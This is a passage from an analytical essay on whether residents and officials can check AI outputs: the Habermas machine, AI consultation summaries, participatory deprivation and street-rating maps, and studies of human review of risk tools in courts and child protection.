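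A separate experiment suggests that trust in such stories depends partly on how they are told. Parents from elsewhere in the country read stories on the same topics, rewritten to stress either experiences or opinions. On average, they rated their trust in the people in the stories at 3.64 out of 5 for the experience-heavy versions and 3.26 for the opinion-heavy ones, but these ratings do not measure whether the citations were right.

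Overney and colleagues suggest that future projects ask the original contributors whether the stories represent them. This would be manageable because the 124 stories cite only 401 different comments. A district with contact details could send each commenter the stories that quote them and ask for corrections. The other 84 per cent of the 2,480 comments appear in no story, so the people who wrote them would have no wording to correct. The district would need to ask them a different question, such as whether the list of themes covers what they said.

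### The Habermas machine

One set of experiments did ask contributors to correct the summary. The Habermas machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a pair of language models that writes a statement of a group's common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. A round takes about 15 minutes:

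1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements. The other predicts how each person would rank them, and the program counts those predictions as votes in an election.
3. Participants rate and rank the leading drafts.
4. They write critiques of the winner, and the machine uses these to draft revised statements.
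5. They rank the revisions, then choose between the best original and the best revised statement.

Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have done so only because it came later, or because they had put work into it. To test this, the researchers ran 50 more groups in which everyone wrote critiques, but only some of the new statements came from a machine that had received the critiques. Participants ranked those statements higher, so their critiques improved the text by their own standards. The mapping projects have not yet made this comparison.

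In another test, one person in each group received some training and wrote a competing statement, with a bonus promised if it won. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. So participants may have preferred the machine's statements more for their writing than for their faithfulness to what people had said.

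The critiques helped minorities in particular. On a scale from 0 (the majority's position) to 1 (the minority's), the first statements were at 0.29, exactly in proportion to the average minority share of 29 per cent, and the revised ones were at 0.36. By contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority opinions. Its 4,500 participants wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary represented them, but could not ask for changes. The two studies also differ in other ways, including group size, but the chance to object is a plausible reason for their different results.

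People's views also changed while they were checking. After using the machine, groups were about eight percentage points less divided, while groups that only read one another's opinions did not change. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said that the final statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. This is welcome if the aim is agreement, but a problem if the aim is to record accurately what people think, because a statement can fit a group only because its members have moved towards it. Asking participants whether the statement also matches what they first wrote would help to show whether it reflects their original views or they moved towards it.

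The procedure would still produce a winner even if a participant strongly disagreed with every statement. Participants did not vote on whether the group had any common ground to state. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure "a very controlled form of deliberation", since members never talk to each other directly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics who argue more broadly that approving a statement is not enough, and that participants must be able to trace how it used their words, contest that use and change it.

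The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary chatbots could now do the same job. They also want tools that continuously check whether the statements treat participants fairly. Even with better models, participants must still read the drafts and write critiques. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. If a representative also approves the final statement, the person it represents has checked nothing unless they review what it did.

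### Can residents correct the summaries that governments use?

AI summaries can save public bodies time. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a British government blog post, describes a trial by planners in and around Cambridge. Their tool summarised three planning consultations in 16 minutes, a job that took 18.5 hours by hand. The trial also compared the quality of the AI and manual summaries. This comparison can show whether the tool matches the planners' reading of the comments, but only the residents who wrote the comments can say whether either summary captures what they meant. Planners could use some of the time saved to ask them.

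Open Council Network, a website with AI summaries of council meetings, lets anyone report a factual error by email. Its staff review every report and change the published summary where they think it appropriate. They generally don't change the source documents and recordings, so readers can still check the summary against them. This gives readers more influence than a rating would, although the staff make the final decision. But the summaries cover what happened at a meeting, which is easier to verify than what a whole town thinks.

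When thousands of people have commented, few will read a summary closely enough to notice that their point is missing. A program can help find such omissions. Mahajan, in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, measured how closely the official summaries of Canada's 2025 consultation on AI strategy matched the meaning of each submission, across two topics and 2,861 participants. On average, the summaries covered the submissions better than random text of the same length, though whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the language model used to compare meanings. The poorly covered submissions were concentrated among those that criticised educational technology or distrusted technology and its oversight. A low score does not prove that a summary left something out, since the program may have missed a paraphrase, but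 reviewers could start by asking the people who wrote those submissions whether their points are missing.

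## Who speaks for a community, and what does taking part cost it?

Many of the people who check maps, pictures and summaries take part because an organisation invited them. For *Whose city is it?*, Campomanes, Abascal and colleagues (2026) recruited 71 residents of deprived neighbourhoods in Accra with the help of community leaders, aiming to include men and women of different ages. For *Street review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) contacted more than 100 community organisations in Montreal. Thirty-five people showed interest, 28 gave an interview, and 12 came to rate photographs of streets.

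Each step favours certain people. Leaders know the residents who come to meetings, organisations know their own members, and long sessions suit people with free time. The volunteers' corrections can still be right, and anyone can check a report that a clinic has closed by going there. But a tally of these volunteers' opinions doesn't show that the community approves of a map.

### What a claim of approval would need

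A survey of approval needs a list of everyone who could be asked, and informal settlements rarely have one. *A protocol for a multi-site, spatially-referenced household survey in slum settings* explains how to make one. Surveyors draw a map from satellite images, correct it on the ground, find out what each building is for and list every household inside. They then choose a sample spread across the settlement. Without such a list, a survey is likely to miss people who move often or whom officials don't recognise as residents. These people are also likely to be among the poorest and least healthy.

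The sample also has to be large enough. If 9 of 12 randomly chosen residents approve of a map, the true share could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. With 400 residents and 75 per cent approval, the margin of error is about four points. But if one resident in 20 uses a wheelchair, the sample will include only about 20 wheelchair users. If 15 of them approve, the true share among wheelchair users could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. To report their view separately, the surveyors would have to seek out more of them.

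Even a perfect sample only measures opinion and doesn't authorise anyone to bargain with the city over what happens next. For that, residents need representatives they can choose and replace.

### Rating streets in Montreal

Street Review, the Montreal project, set out to record how different people judge the same street. Mushkani and Koseki gave priority to people whom planners often overlook, such as recent immigrants and people with limited mobility, so the participants were not meant to be a cross-section of the city. According to *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani's doctoral thesis, residents gave more than 600 adjectives for streets. The researchers decided how to group these into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity (roughly, how welcome different people would feel).

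*Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) compares six categories of rater, with two people in each: LGBTQ+ people, people with limited mobility, older women, younger women, older men and younger men. The 12 raters judged three spots on each of 20 streets, using two photographs per spot and a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). They first scored the spots alone, then agreed on joint scores in small-group discussions.

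Some LGBTQ+ participants rated Rue de la Commune 4 for accessibility, the top score, while wheelchair users rated it 1. LGBTQ+ participants often liked lively streets with flags or other signs of acceptance, but older people tended to mark the same streets down for noise and crowding. Some participants found a police presence reassuring, while others felt excluded by it.

Discussion settled some of these disagreements, especially where one person had noticed a ramp that another had missed, but it did not settle differences in values. With only two people in each category, the scores can't show what older people or LGBTQ+ people in Montreal generally think. They are better evidence about physical barriers, because one wheelchair user who can't get past a kerb is enough to show that the kerb is a problem.

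### One average or a score for each group?

Suppose 100 people use two streets, and ten of them are in wheelchairs. Street A is attractive but has steps, and Street B is plain and level. They rate accessibility as follows:

| | Street A | Street B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people who walk | 4 | 3 |
| 10 wheelchair users | 1 | 3 |
| Average per person | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Average of the two groups | 2.5 | 3.0 |

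A city that averages over people would repair Street B first, while one that averages over groups would start with Street A. Neither average describes anyone's experience of Street A. The group average of 2.5 falls between "limited accessibility" and generally accessible with some difficult areas on the Montreal scale, which suggests modest repairs such as smoother paving. But the people who walk don't need smoother paving, and the wheelchair users still couldn't get past the steps. The city could see from the separate scores, 4 for people who walk and 1 for wheelchair users, that the problem is wheelchair access.

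Mushkani and colleagues propose a formula that gives more weight to groups whose scores are far from the current average. They tried it on the inclusivity of one street, which the six groups had rated 3.0, 2.0, 1.7, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.7. The plain average is 2.07, and two rounds of the formula raised it to 2.20, slightly closer to the 2.6 that participants had agreed on after talking. But the formula still produced a single number, and a group could gain influence by exaggerating its score.

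Reporting every group's result has problems too. If a category has only two people, each can work out the other's score from the average. People also belong to several categories at once. The two interviewees with limited mobility, for example, were also older women. And the usual categories leave out some causes of disagreement. Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* that people's views of streets vary with personality as well as demographic traits.

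*The urban right to AI* supports using accessibility and aesthetics as benchmarks for cities, as long as the accessibility results are kept for each group. It recommends public discussion for inclusivity, because participants agreed much less about it. For accessibility, I think cities should usually act on the lowest group's score, because wheelchair users can't use a street with steps, however much everyone else likes it.

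### What the trained model kept

Mushkani and Koseki trained a model to extend the ratings to the rest of the city. One program labels the parts of a street photograph, such as pavement, wall or vegetation. A second uses those labels and the photograph's colours to produce scores on four criteria for each of the six categories and for the whole group, 28 in all. The separate scores preserve disagreements between the categories, and the researchers used them to draw separate maps from about 45,000 public photographs.

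The model explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores on test photographs, but the test covered only about nine spots. Other spots on the same streets could be in the training data, which would make the test easier than one on unfamiliar streets. *The urban right to AI* acknowledges that the 15,000 labelled photographs contain only 60 independent examples, because the researchers had about 250 photographs of each spot and gave every photograph of a spot the same ratings. The citywide map for people with limited mobility is based on two people's ratings of those 60 spots.

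The model reproduced participants' ratings better than their reasons for them. Pavements and building fronts influenced its scores most. Greenery had little effect, although participants had felt strongly about it, and the model handled cultural symbols poorly. If LGBTQ+ participants liked a street for its flags, the model could match their score only by relying on the street's walls and pavements. It might then predict that a street with similar walls and no flags would be just as welcoming.

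### Can a model stand in for residents?

SLUMAP, a project that maps informal settlements from satellite images, tried to predict residents' opinions directly. It held 21 workshops with 186 residents of seven settlements in Nairobi. Residents compared pairs of satellite images, each showing a 100-metre square, and chose the better place to live. The researchers turned more than a million of these votes into a score for each square. Abascal, Vanhuysse and colleagues (2024), in *AI perceives like a local*, then trained models to predict the scores from the images, and deep learning worked best. SLUMAP's summary describes the accuracy as high but gives no figure.

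In the Accra project, Campomanes and colleagues trained one "AI-voter" on the choices of the 71 residents and another on those of 15 planning professionals. The first picked the same image as the residents 68 per cent of the time and the second matched the planners 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Because residents disagree with one another, no model could match every vote. Asking several people about the same pairs of images would show the highest score a model could reach.

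The 68 per cent may not hold across the whole city. People voted on about 660 of the 6,800 squares, and the model was meant to judge the other 6,100. Each of those 660 appeared in roughly 90 of the residents' pairs, so if the researchers divided the data by pair, they tested the model mostly on squares that were also in its training data.

Campomanes and colleagues also report that planners rated 82 per cent of squares higher than residents did. That comparison is doubtful because participants chose between pairs of squares, so their votes give only relative preferences and can't show that planners think better of the city as a whole. The researchers also rescaled each group's results to run from 0 to 1, and a few very unpopular squares can push all the others towards the top of such a scale. The differences in ranking are more informative. Residents ranked dense coastal areas near the bottom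 and planners did not, while planners objected more to dense riverside areas.

The case for such models is mainly practical. Comparing every pair of squares in Accra would take 23 million votes, so residents could never finish the map, but a model can fill it in. It can also show planners, before they settle on a plan, where their preferences probably differ from residents'. Campomanes and colleagues present the model as an addition to public participation, not a replacement.

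But the model uses only satellite images, which don't show the sense of belonging or the nearby jobs that residents talked about at the workshops. Residents can also change their minds, explain a choice or demand something in return, which the model can't do for them. General-purpose AI has a similar weakness. *Do Vision–Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) found that models agreed with people more about visible features of streets than about subjective impressions. Newer models may do better, but current residents would still need to check them.

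Training can also lose information about people's indecision. *The urban right to AI* describes an image generator that researchers adjusted using Montreal residents' preferences. The training method required a winner for every pair of pictures, so it could not fully use the answers of people who had no preference. When residents later compared the two models, they preferred the adjusted one 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. The adjusted model therefore won 70 per cent of comparisons if neutral answers are excluded, but only a third if they are included.

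A city could sensibly use the model to choose where to hold the next workshops, for example where it predicts the sharpest disagreement with planners. If the city instead used it to decide that no workshop was needed, residents would lose the chance to tell the city that the model was wrong.

### Time, tiredness and pay

In Accra, residents averaged about 430 comparisons in a one-hour voting session, or one every eight seconds. In Nairobi, the average was more than 5,000 votes per person, which would take over 12 hours at the same pace. Each Montreal rater had 60 spots to score on four criteria, or 240 scores in total, in a session of about three hours that also included discussion and ranking.

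People may choose less carefully as they tire, as the Indonesian villagers perhaps did late in their meetings. Organisers could check by showing some pairs twice, once early and once late. If people contradict themselves more often on pairs repeated near the end, the sessions are too long.

The Montreal project paid its participants, according to Mushkani and colleagues, but some still dropped out before the end. *The urban right to AI* argues that cities must budget for pay, accessibility and facilitation, or participation will exploit people and fail to represent them. Pay affects who can speak, because a street trader loses an afternoon's income by attending, while a charity's employee may attend as part of the job. The payment should be the same whatever people answer, so that nobody can accuse the organisers of buying approval.

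### When a better map helps an evicting authority

Residents who correct a map of an informal settlement may also show the authorities exactly where it is. In Buenos Aires, official recognition brought protection from eviction, but elsewhere the same information could help a government clear the land. Tareke and colleagues explain that the IDEAtlas website shows the public 100-metre squares and keeps sensitive city data in a protected section, partly because of the pressure to evict people in some areas. Campomanes and colleagues used 200-metre squares in Accra, partly because larger squares do not single out households.

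Large squares protect a household better than they protect a settlement. A ten-hectare settlement fills about ten of the public IDEAtlas squares, which is enough for an authority to find it. Passwords help only if they keep out the people who might do harm, and the project's users include local and national governments. Tareke and colleagues do not describe a rule against sharing the password-protected data with agencies that carry out evictions.

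There is little evidence of actual harm from maps. Tareke and colleagues show a settlement in Nairobi that disappeared after an eviction, but they do not link the eviction to a map. Such a link would be hard to prove, since officials who want to clear a settlement can usually find it without a researcher's map. *Geospatial Epidemiology in Low‐Resource Settings* warns that maps of HIV or tuberculosis hotspots can lead to discrimination against whole neighbourhoods, even when they hide individual addresses.

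Staying off the map can also harm a settlement. *Comparing Volunteered Data Acquisition Methods on Informal Settlements* points out that without data, planners underestimate the need for services and may draw up plans that leave out or replace the settlement. Its comparison of two mapping projects suggests that residents should decide whether to be mapped. Residents took part in the São Paulo project, but in Mexico City the study found that volunteers can map a settlement while ignoring its residents' goals, or even working against them.

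Clear cases of communities refusing to be mapped are hard to find, perhaps partly because nobody needs residents' permission to trace their roofs from a satellite image. Residents who refuse to take part may miss the workshop and still be mapped. Validation platforms seldom offer refusal as an option either. On the IDEAMAPS website, a resident can change a square from high to low deprivation, but the voting instructions don't describe any way to ask for its removal.

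### Participation after the decision

Critics of participation fear that officials will use it to legitimise what they have already decided. A city might buy a mapping system, decide what it will measure, and then invite residents to correct a few squares on the map. Even if all their corrections were right, the city could present their attendance as support for a system they never chose.

People who run such projects can best reply by pointing to something that changed. Tareke and colleagues, who include a member of Argentina's settlement registry, can point to records that the registry updated with the map's help. Those updates show that the map was useful to officials, but not that residents had power over it. Mushkani and Koseki offer their Montreal maps to planners but describe no city decision that changed because of them.

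*The urban right to AI* gives an academic's answers to three common objections to participation. The first is that it costs too much. The academic replies that cities already pay for consultation on roads and buildings, and should spend in proportion to a system's risks. The second is that residents lack expertise. The academic argues that they can set the goals and the acceptable risks while experts handle the technical settings. The third is that powerful groups will take over, as they have in some aid programmes. In response, the academic recommends rotating members, paying them, using independent facilitators and publishing the rules for decisions.

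These answers rebut the charge of tokenism only if residents can stop something. The thesis therefore recommends that participation begin before a city buys a system, and that oversight groups be able to call for a pause or withdrawal later. An outsider could test a city's sincerity by asking, before the first workshop, which decisions are still open and what will happen if residents say no.

Four workshops with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates helped shape the thesis's procedure for sharing power. According to the thesis, the sample included no residents from outside those groups, and nobody yet knows what the procedure would cost or whether it would change a city's decisions.

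## Does human review make automated decisions more accurate?

Residents who review an automated decision can rarely change it, but officials often can. Laws on automated decisions rely on officials to catch mistakes, and most research on human review has studied officials, other professionals or paid participants in online experiments. Their review makes decisions more accurate only if they fix more errors than they introduce.

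### The condition for review to help

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a family qualifies for aid. Suppose the system is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer fixes a share c of its errors but spoils a share w of its correct outputs. Then:

Accuracy after review = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The first term counts the correct outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer fixes. Review helps only if the total is greater than a, which simplifies to:

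c / w > a / (1 − a)

For a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, a / (1 − a) is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. To improve accuracy, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one, because there are nine times as many right outputs. The next table compares two reviewers who each check 1,000 of this system's decisions.

| | Cautious reviewer | Bold reviewer |
|---|---|---|
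| Share of errors fixed (c) | 40% | 60% |
| Share of correct outputs spoiled (w) | 3% | 10% |
| c / w | 13.3 | 6 |
| Errors fixed, out of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Correct outputs spoiled, out of 900 | 27 | 90 |
| Accuracy after review | 91.3% | 87.0% |

The bold reviewer catches more errors but leaves the decisions less accurate than before. If the system were right only 70 per cent of the time, the same reviewer would raise accuracy to 81 per cent, because c / w would need to exceed only 2.3. More accurate systems are harder to improve, since c / w must exceed 19 at 95 per cent accuracy and 99 at 99 per cent.

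For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is met when more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. An agency could check this by investigating a random sample of its overrides. On a map with three levels, the test is more complicated because a reviewer can replace one wrong level with another. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A child-protection agency might accept more mistakes overall if review led it to miss fewer abused children.

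In-Mind gives the example of a diagnostic program that is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors who are right in 80 per cent. Suppose the diagnosis is yes or no, and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the program's. If the doctors always substitute their own opinion, accuracy falls to 80 per cent. But suppose they feel sure in half of the cases, and are right in 95 per cent of those and 65 per cent of the rest. If they overrule the program only when they feel sure, accuracy rises to 92.5 per cent, even though their own diagnoses are still right in only 80 per cent of cases overall.

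### People with AI, compared with either alone

Experiments suggest that people often lack this knowledge. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This is close to human review, although many participants were using the AI's advice to make a decision, not checking one that had already been made.

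On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The next table shows the second comparison as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| Results included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
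|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Tasks that create something, such as a text or picture | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |

The last two rows matter most for human review. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an earlier study that used the same design and equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI alone 73 per cent, but people using the AI reached only 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI alone 73 per cent, but people using the AI reached 90 per cent. To raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better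 at judging when to rely on the AI.

The average probably makes the combination look slightly too weak. In each experiment, the combination is compared with whichever scored higher alone, the human or the AI, and the higher of two uncertain scores is more likely to have been inflated by luck. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office or hospital.

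In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI, which produces text or pictures, and combine their results. As of October 2026, the analysis covered 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), so stronger AI has not removed that shortfall. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI working alone, so the second figure rests on a small part of the evidence. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

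People and AI together tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task, which may encourage people who design review procedures. In 2024, only three experiments had such a division planned in advance, too few to show a clear effect. The newer evidence is stronger but doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

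### Following too often and overriding too often

Human reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how this bias causes omission errors, in which a reviewer overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a reviewer acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. Time pressure and complex tasks seem to encourage automation bias, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

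The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes reject its advice even when it is usually better than their own judgement. Automation bias lowers c because reviewers fix fewer errors, while aversion raises w because they spoil more correct outputs. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may only replace one problem with the other, because they will probably change more correct outputs as well as more incorrect ones. This helps only if they can tell which outputs are correct.

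Reviewers' habits also change as they use a system. A reviewer may check every output in the first week and hardly any in the sixth month, or may start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes. They recommend giving some people the tool from the start, introducing it to others at different times, and taking it away from some who have grown used to it. Taking it away would show whether people still make good decisions without it.

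### Predicting who will return to court

Two experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen show how reviewers can make a tool's predictions worse. In the first, Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, gave 554 online participants short profiles of real US defendants whom courts had released before trial. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date. Some also saw the prediction of a statistical tool based on five facts, such as age and previous arrests. The researchers knew what each defendant had actually done, so they could score every estimate:

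Score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. A prediction of 50 per cent always scores 0.75, and a perfect prediction scores 1.

| | People alone | People with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Defendants who kept the terms but whom the prediction marked as likely to break them | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

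The tool made people's predictions more accurate, but their judgement did not improve on the tool's own predictions. The few participants who said they had followed it completely scored highest. Those who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse, so confidence would have been a bad guide to when to overrule the tool.

Participants also treated black and white defendants differently. When the tool predicted a higher risk than people would have guessed unaided, it moved their estimates about 68 per cent of the way to its prediction for black defendants and 54 per cent for white ones. Participants predicted a higher risk than the tool did in 30 per cent of cases for black defendants and 22 per cent for white ones. Green and Chen attribute this second gap to factors such as previous arrests, which were more common among the black defendants. The tool's predictions already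 accounted for those arrests, so participants who raised the risk because of them counted them twice.

For the second experiment in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen recruited 1,156 people to judge defendants and 732 to judge loan applicants. They compared unaided predictions with five ways of using a tool: seeing its prediction, starting with that prediction already filled in, seeing an explanation of it, learning the true outcome after each case, or making a prediction first and revising it after seeing the tool's.

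Participants were most accurate in both settings when they made their own prediction before seeing the tool's. This supports asking residents to rate a map square before they see the model's colour, though the participants had no special knowledge of the people they judged. The version in which participants learned the outcomes was the only one that did not reliably improve on unaided predictions. No version led participants to rely on the tool more when it was more accurate.

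The task was also very hard for the participants. About 32 per cent of the defendants in the second experiment broke the terms of release, so someone who answered "30 per cent" every time would have scored 0.78. The average participant scored 0.77 and the tool 0.80. Judges have more experience and hear the case, so these results raise concerns about review by people with little experience or information to add, but are weaker evidence about review by experts.

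### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that experts often do no better. Green examined 41 policy documents, mostly laws and bills. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require an official to have the final say, and some demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Police in London, for example, thought a face-recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants and often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

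The evidence on judges is stronger on harshness and unequal treatment than on accuracy, because when a judge jails someone whom the tool would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. The evidence is still a serious problem for a policy that expects judges to correct a tool's bias.

Frequent disagreement with the system is a poor measure of oversight, though some guidance treats it as a sign that oversight is real. In the example above, the bold reviewer changed 150 decisions and the cautious one changed 67, but only the cautious one made the decisions more accurate. Green argues that if officials can't trust a system unless reviewers override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

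Green is more worried that an ineffective reviewer makes a bad system easier to adopt. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. They could use the system only after public review and approval. This would force an agency to find out whether review helps before relying on it, though it would not make each reviewer better.

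### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

In a European Commission experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions, the kind of work that the Commission's own rules cover. The professionals received advice from an AI system that either discriminated or had been programmed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), which presented the findings for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

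These professionals rejected almost half of the advice, so they were not approving everything, but they rejected advice from fair and biased systems equally often. A reviewer who is just as likely to change a right output as a wrong one has a c / w of 1, and improves accuracy only if the system is wrong more than half the time. The experiment compared whole systems, not right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't measure c and w directly. But it suggests that the professionals either could not tell which system was discriminating, or could tell but did not act on it.

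It can also be unclear what the fair decision would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an official who oversees a hiring system under the European Union's AI Act. The company that built the system may have used a statistical measure of fairness, while European courts have relied more on context to decide what counts as discrimination. If the official accepts a recommendation that meets the company's measure, anyone claiming automation bias must first show that the recommendation was wrong. The same difficulty arises when a resident disagrees with a deprivation map that is based on a different definition of deprivation from their own.

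### Call workers who saw the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced more encouraging evidence about professional reviewers. Call workers there decide whether reports of possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children, based on public records. The highest-risk cases were flagged, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave them uninvestigated. The county later discovered that the tool had misread some records, often as zeros, and had shown some incorrect scores.

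De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases but only 57 per cent of those that should not have been flagged. They also noticed many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest.

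Those figures show that the workers had some ability to detect errors, but not that they made better decisions than a correctly working tool would have. If a fifth of the flags were wrong, workers would have overridden 43 per cent of the wrong flags, but also about 32 per cent of the right ones. If every override of a right flag were a mistake, their review would have added more errors than it removed. However, many of those overrides may have been sensible, because the score summarised a family's history, and a call about a family with a long history may give no reason to investigate.

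Unlike the participants in Green and Chen's experiments, the workers could look up the original records, which were often right when the tool's inputs were wrong, and they knew what the caller had said. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that new staff trained with the tool might not be as good at spotting its errors.

### A randomised trial in child protection

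Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The tool used family history but not the new allegation, which the team read and discussed. Workers could ignore the score.

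The researchers measured harm to children from hospital records, so that they did not have to rely on the agency's own judgement. They combined six measures, including injuries and urgent admissions, into one index. Access to the tool reduced harm on this index by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change that seems to have come largely from fewer children with extremely bad outcomes. Teams investigated about 30 per cent of cases with or without the tool, but with it they were better at leaving out children who later proved to be safe.

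They did this without following the score. Families with high scores were no more likely to be investigated when the team could see the score than when it could not. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score instead drew attention to related matters, such as who had custody and whether a family's circumstances had recently changed.

The trial therefore shows that an algorithm can help professionals. It could not directly test whether the professionals improved on the algorithm, because it had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. State law ruled out such a group by requiring investigations in some cases whatever the score. Grimon and Mills simulated one by assuming that the algorithm would investigate the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Where workers had investigated a child and the algorithm would not have, Grimon and Mills assumed in the algorithm's favour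 that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.

| Comparison | Result | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: workers with the tool and workers without it | 0.05 standard deviations lower with the tool | Yes (p = 0.046) |
| Injury admissions: workers with the tool and workers without it | 21% lower with the tool | Not at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068) |
| Harm: workers with the tool and the simulated algorithm alone | Lower for workers with the tool, under realistic assumptions | No |
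| Investigations of Hispanic and low-income children: the simulated algorithm alone and workers alone | More by the algorithm | Yes |

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the tool would outperform the algorithm alone. The evidence on children's health is weaker than this conclusion implies, because chance could explain the difference. However, the simulation's assumptions favoured the algorithm, so the workers' real advantage may be larger than the results suggest. The case for human review is stronger on equal treatment. Differences in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all smaller for workers with the tool than for the algorithm alone, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

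The tool may also have corrected some of the workers' errors. Without it, they investigated low-scoring black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but this gap largely disappeared with it. Only 170 children in the trial were black, so the size of the change is uncertain.

The same workers handled families with and without scores. Wang and Baiocchi warn that this design can give misleading results if people's habits change. For example, if the tool taught workers to ask better questions about every family, the trial would understate the tool's benefit. Grimon and Mills found no sign of such learning, but they could not rule it out.

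### When might residents do better than professionals?

The clearest successes involve reviewers who had information the system lacked. The social workers in Colorado had read the new allegation, and the call workers in Allegheny County could check records the tool had misread. The participants who judged defendants saw almost nothing the tool lacked except race and sex, and they made its predictions worse.

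This suggests the hypothesis that residents will improve an automated judgement more than professionals do when the residents know relevant facts that neither the model nor the professionals have. These would mostly be facts that a satellite image doesn't show, such as how often a road floods.

Few studies directly test whether human review makes automated decisions more accurate. Residents' votes have exposed errors in deprivation maps, but the mapping projects have not used data from other sources to measure how many correct map squares the same residents would make wrong. The Indonesian aid trials give reason for caution, because villagers' local knowledge did not make their lists more accurate than the formula's by the government's measure. People's judgements can mix useful knowledge with guesses, a different idea of poverty or, where money is at stake, an interest in the result.

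Residents could report whether the tap runs, how long the queue is and what a container of water costs, and the model could combine their answers with data on the rest of the city. This would use residents' knowledge without asking them to guess how their street ranks among thousands they have never seen. They would still need a say in what the ranking should measure.

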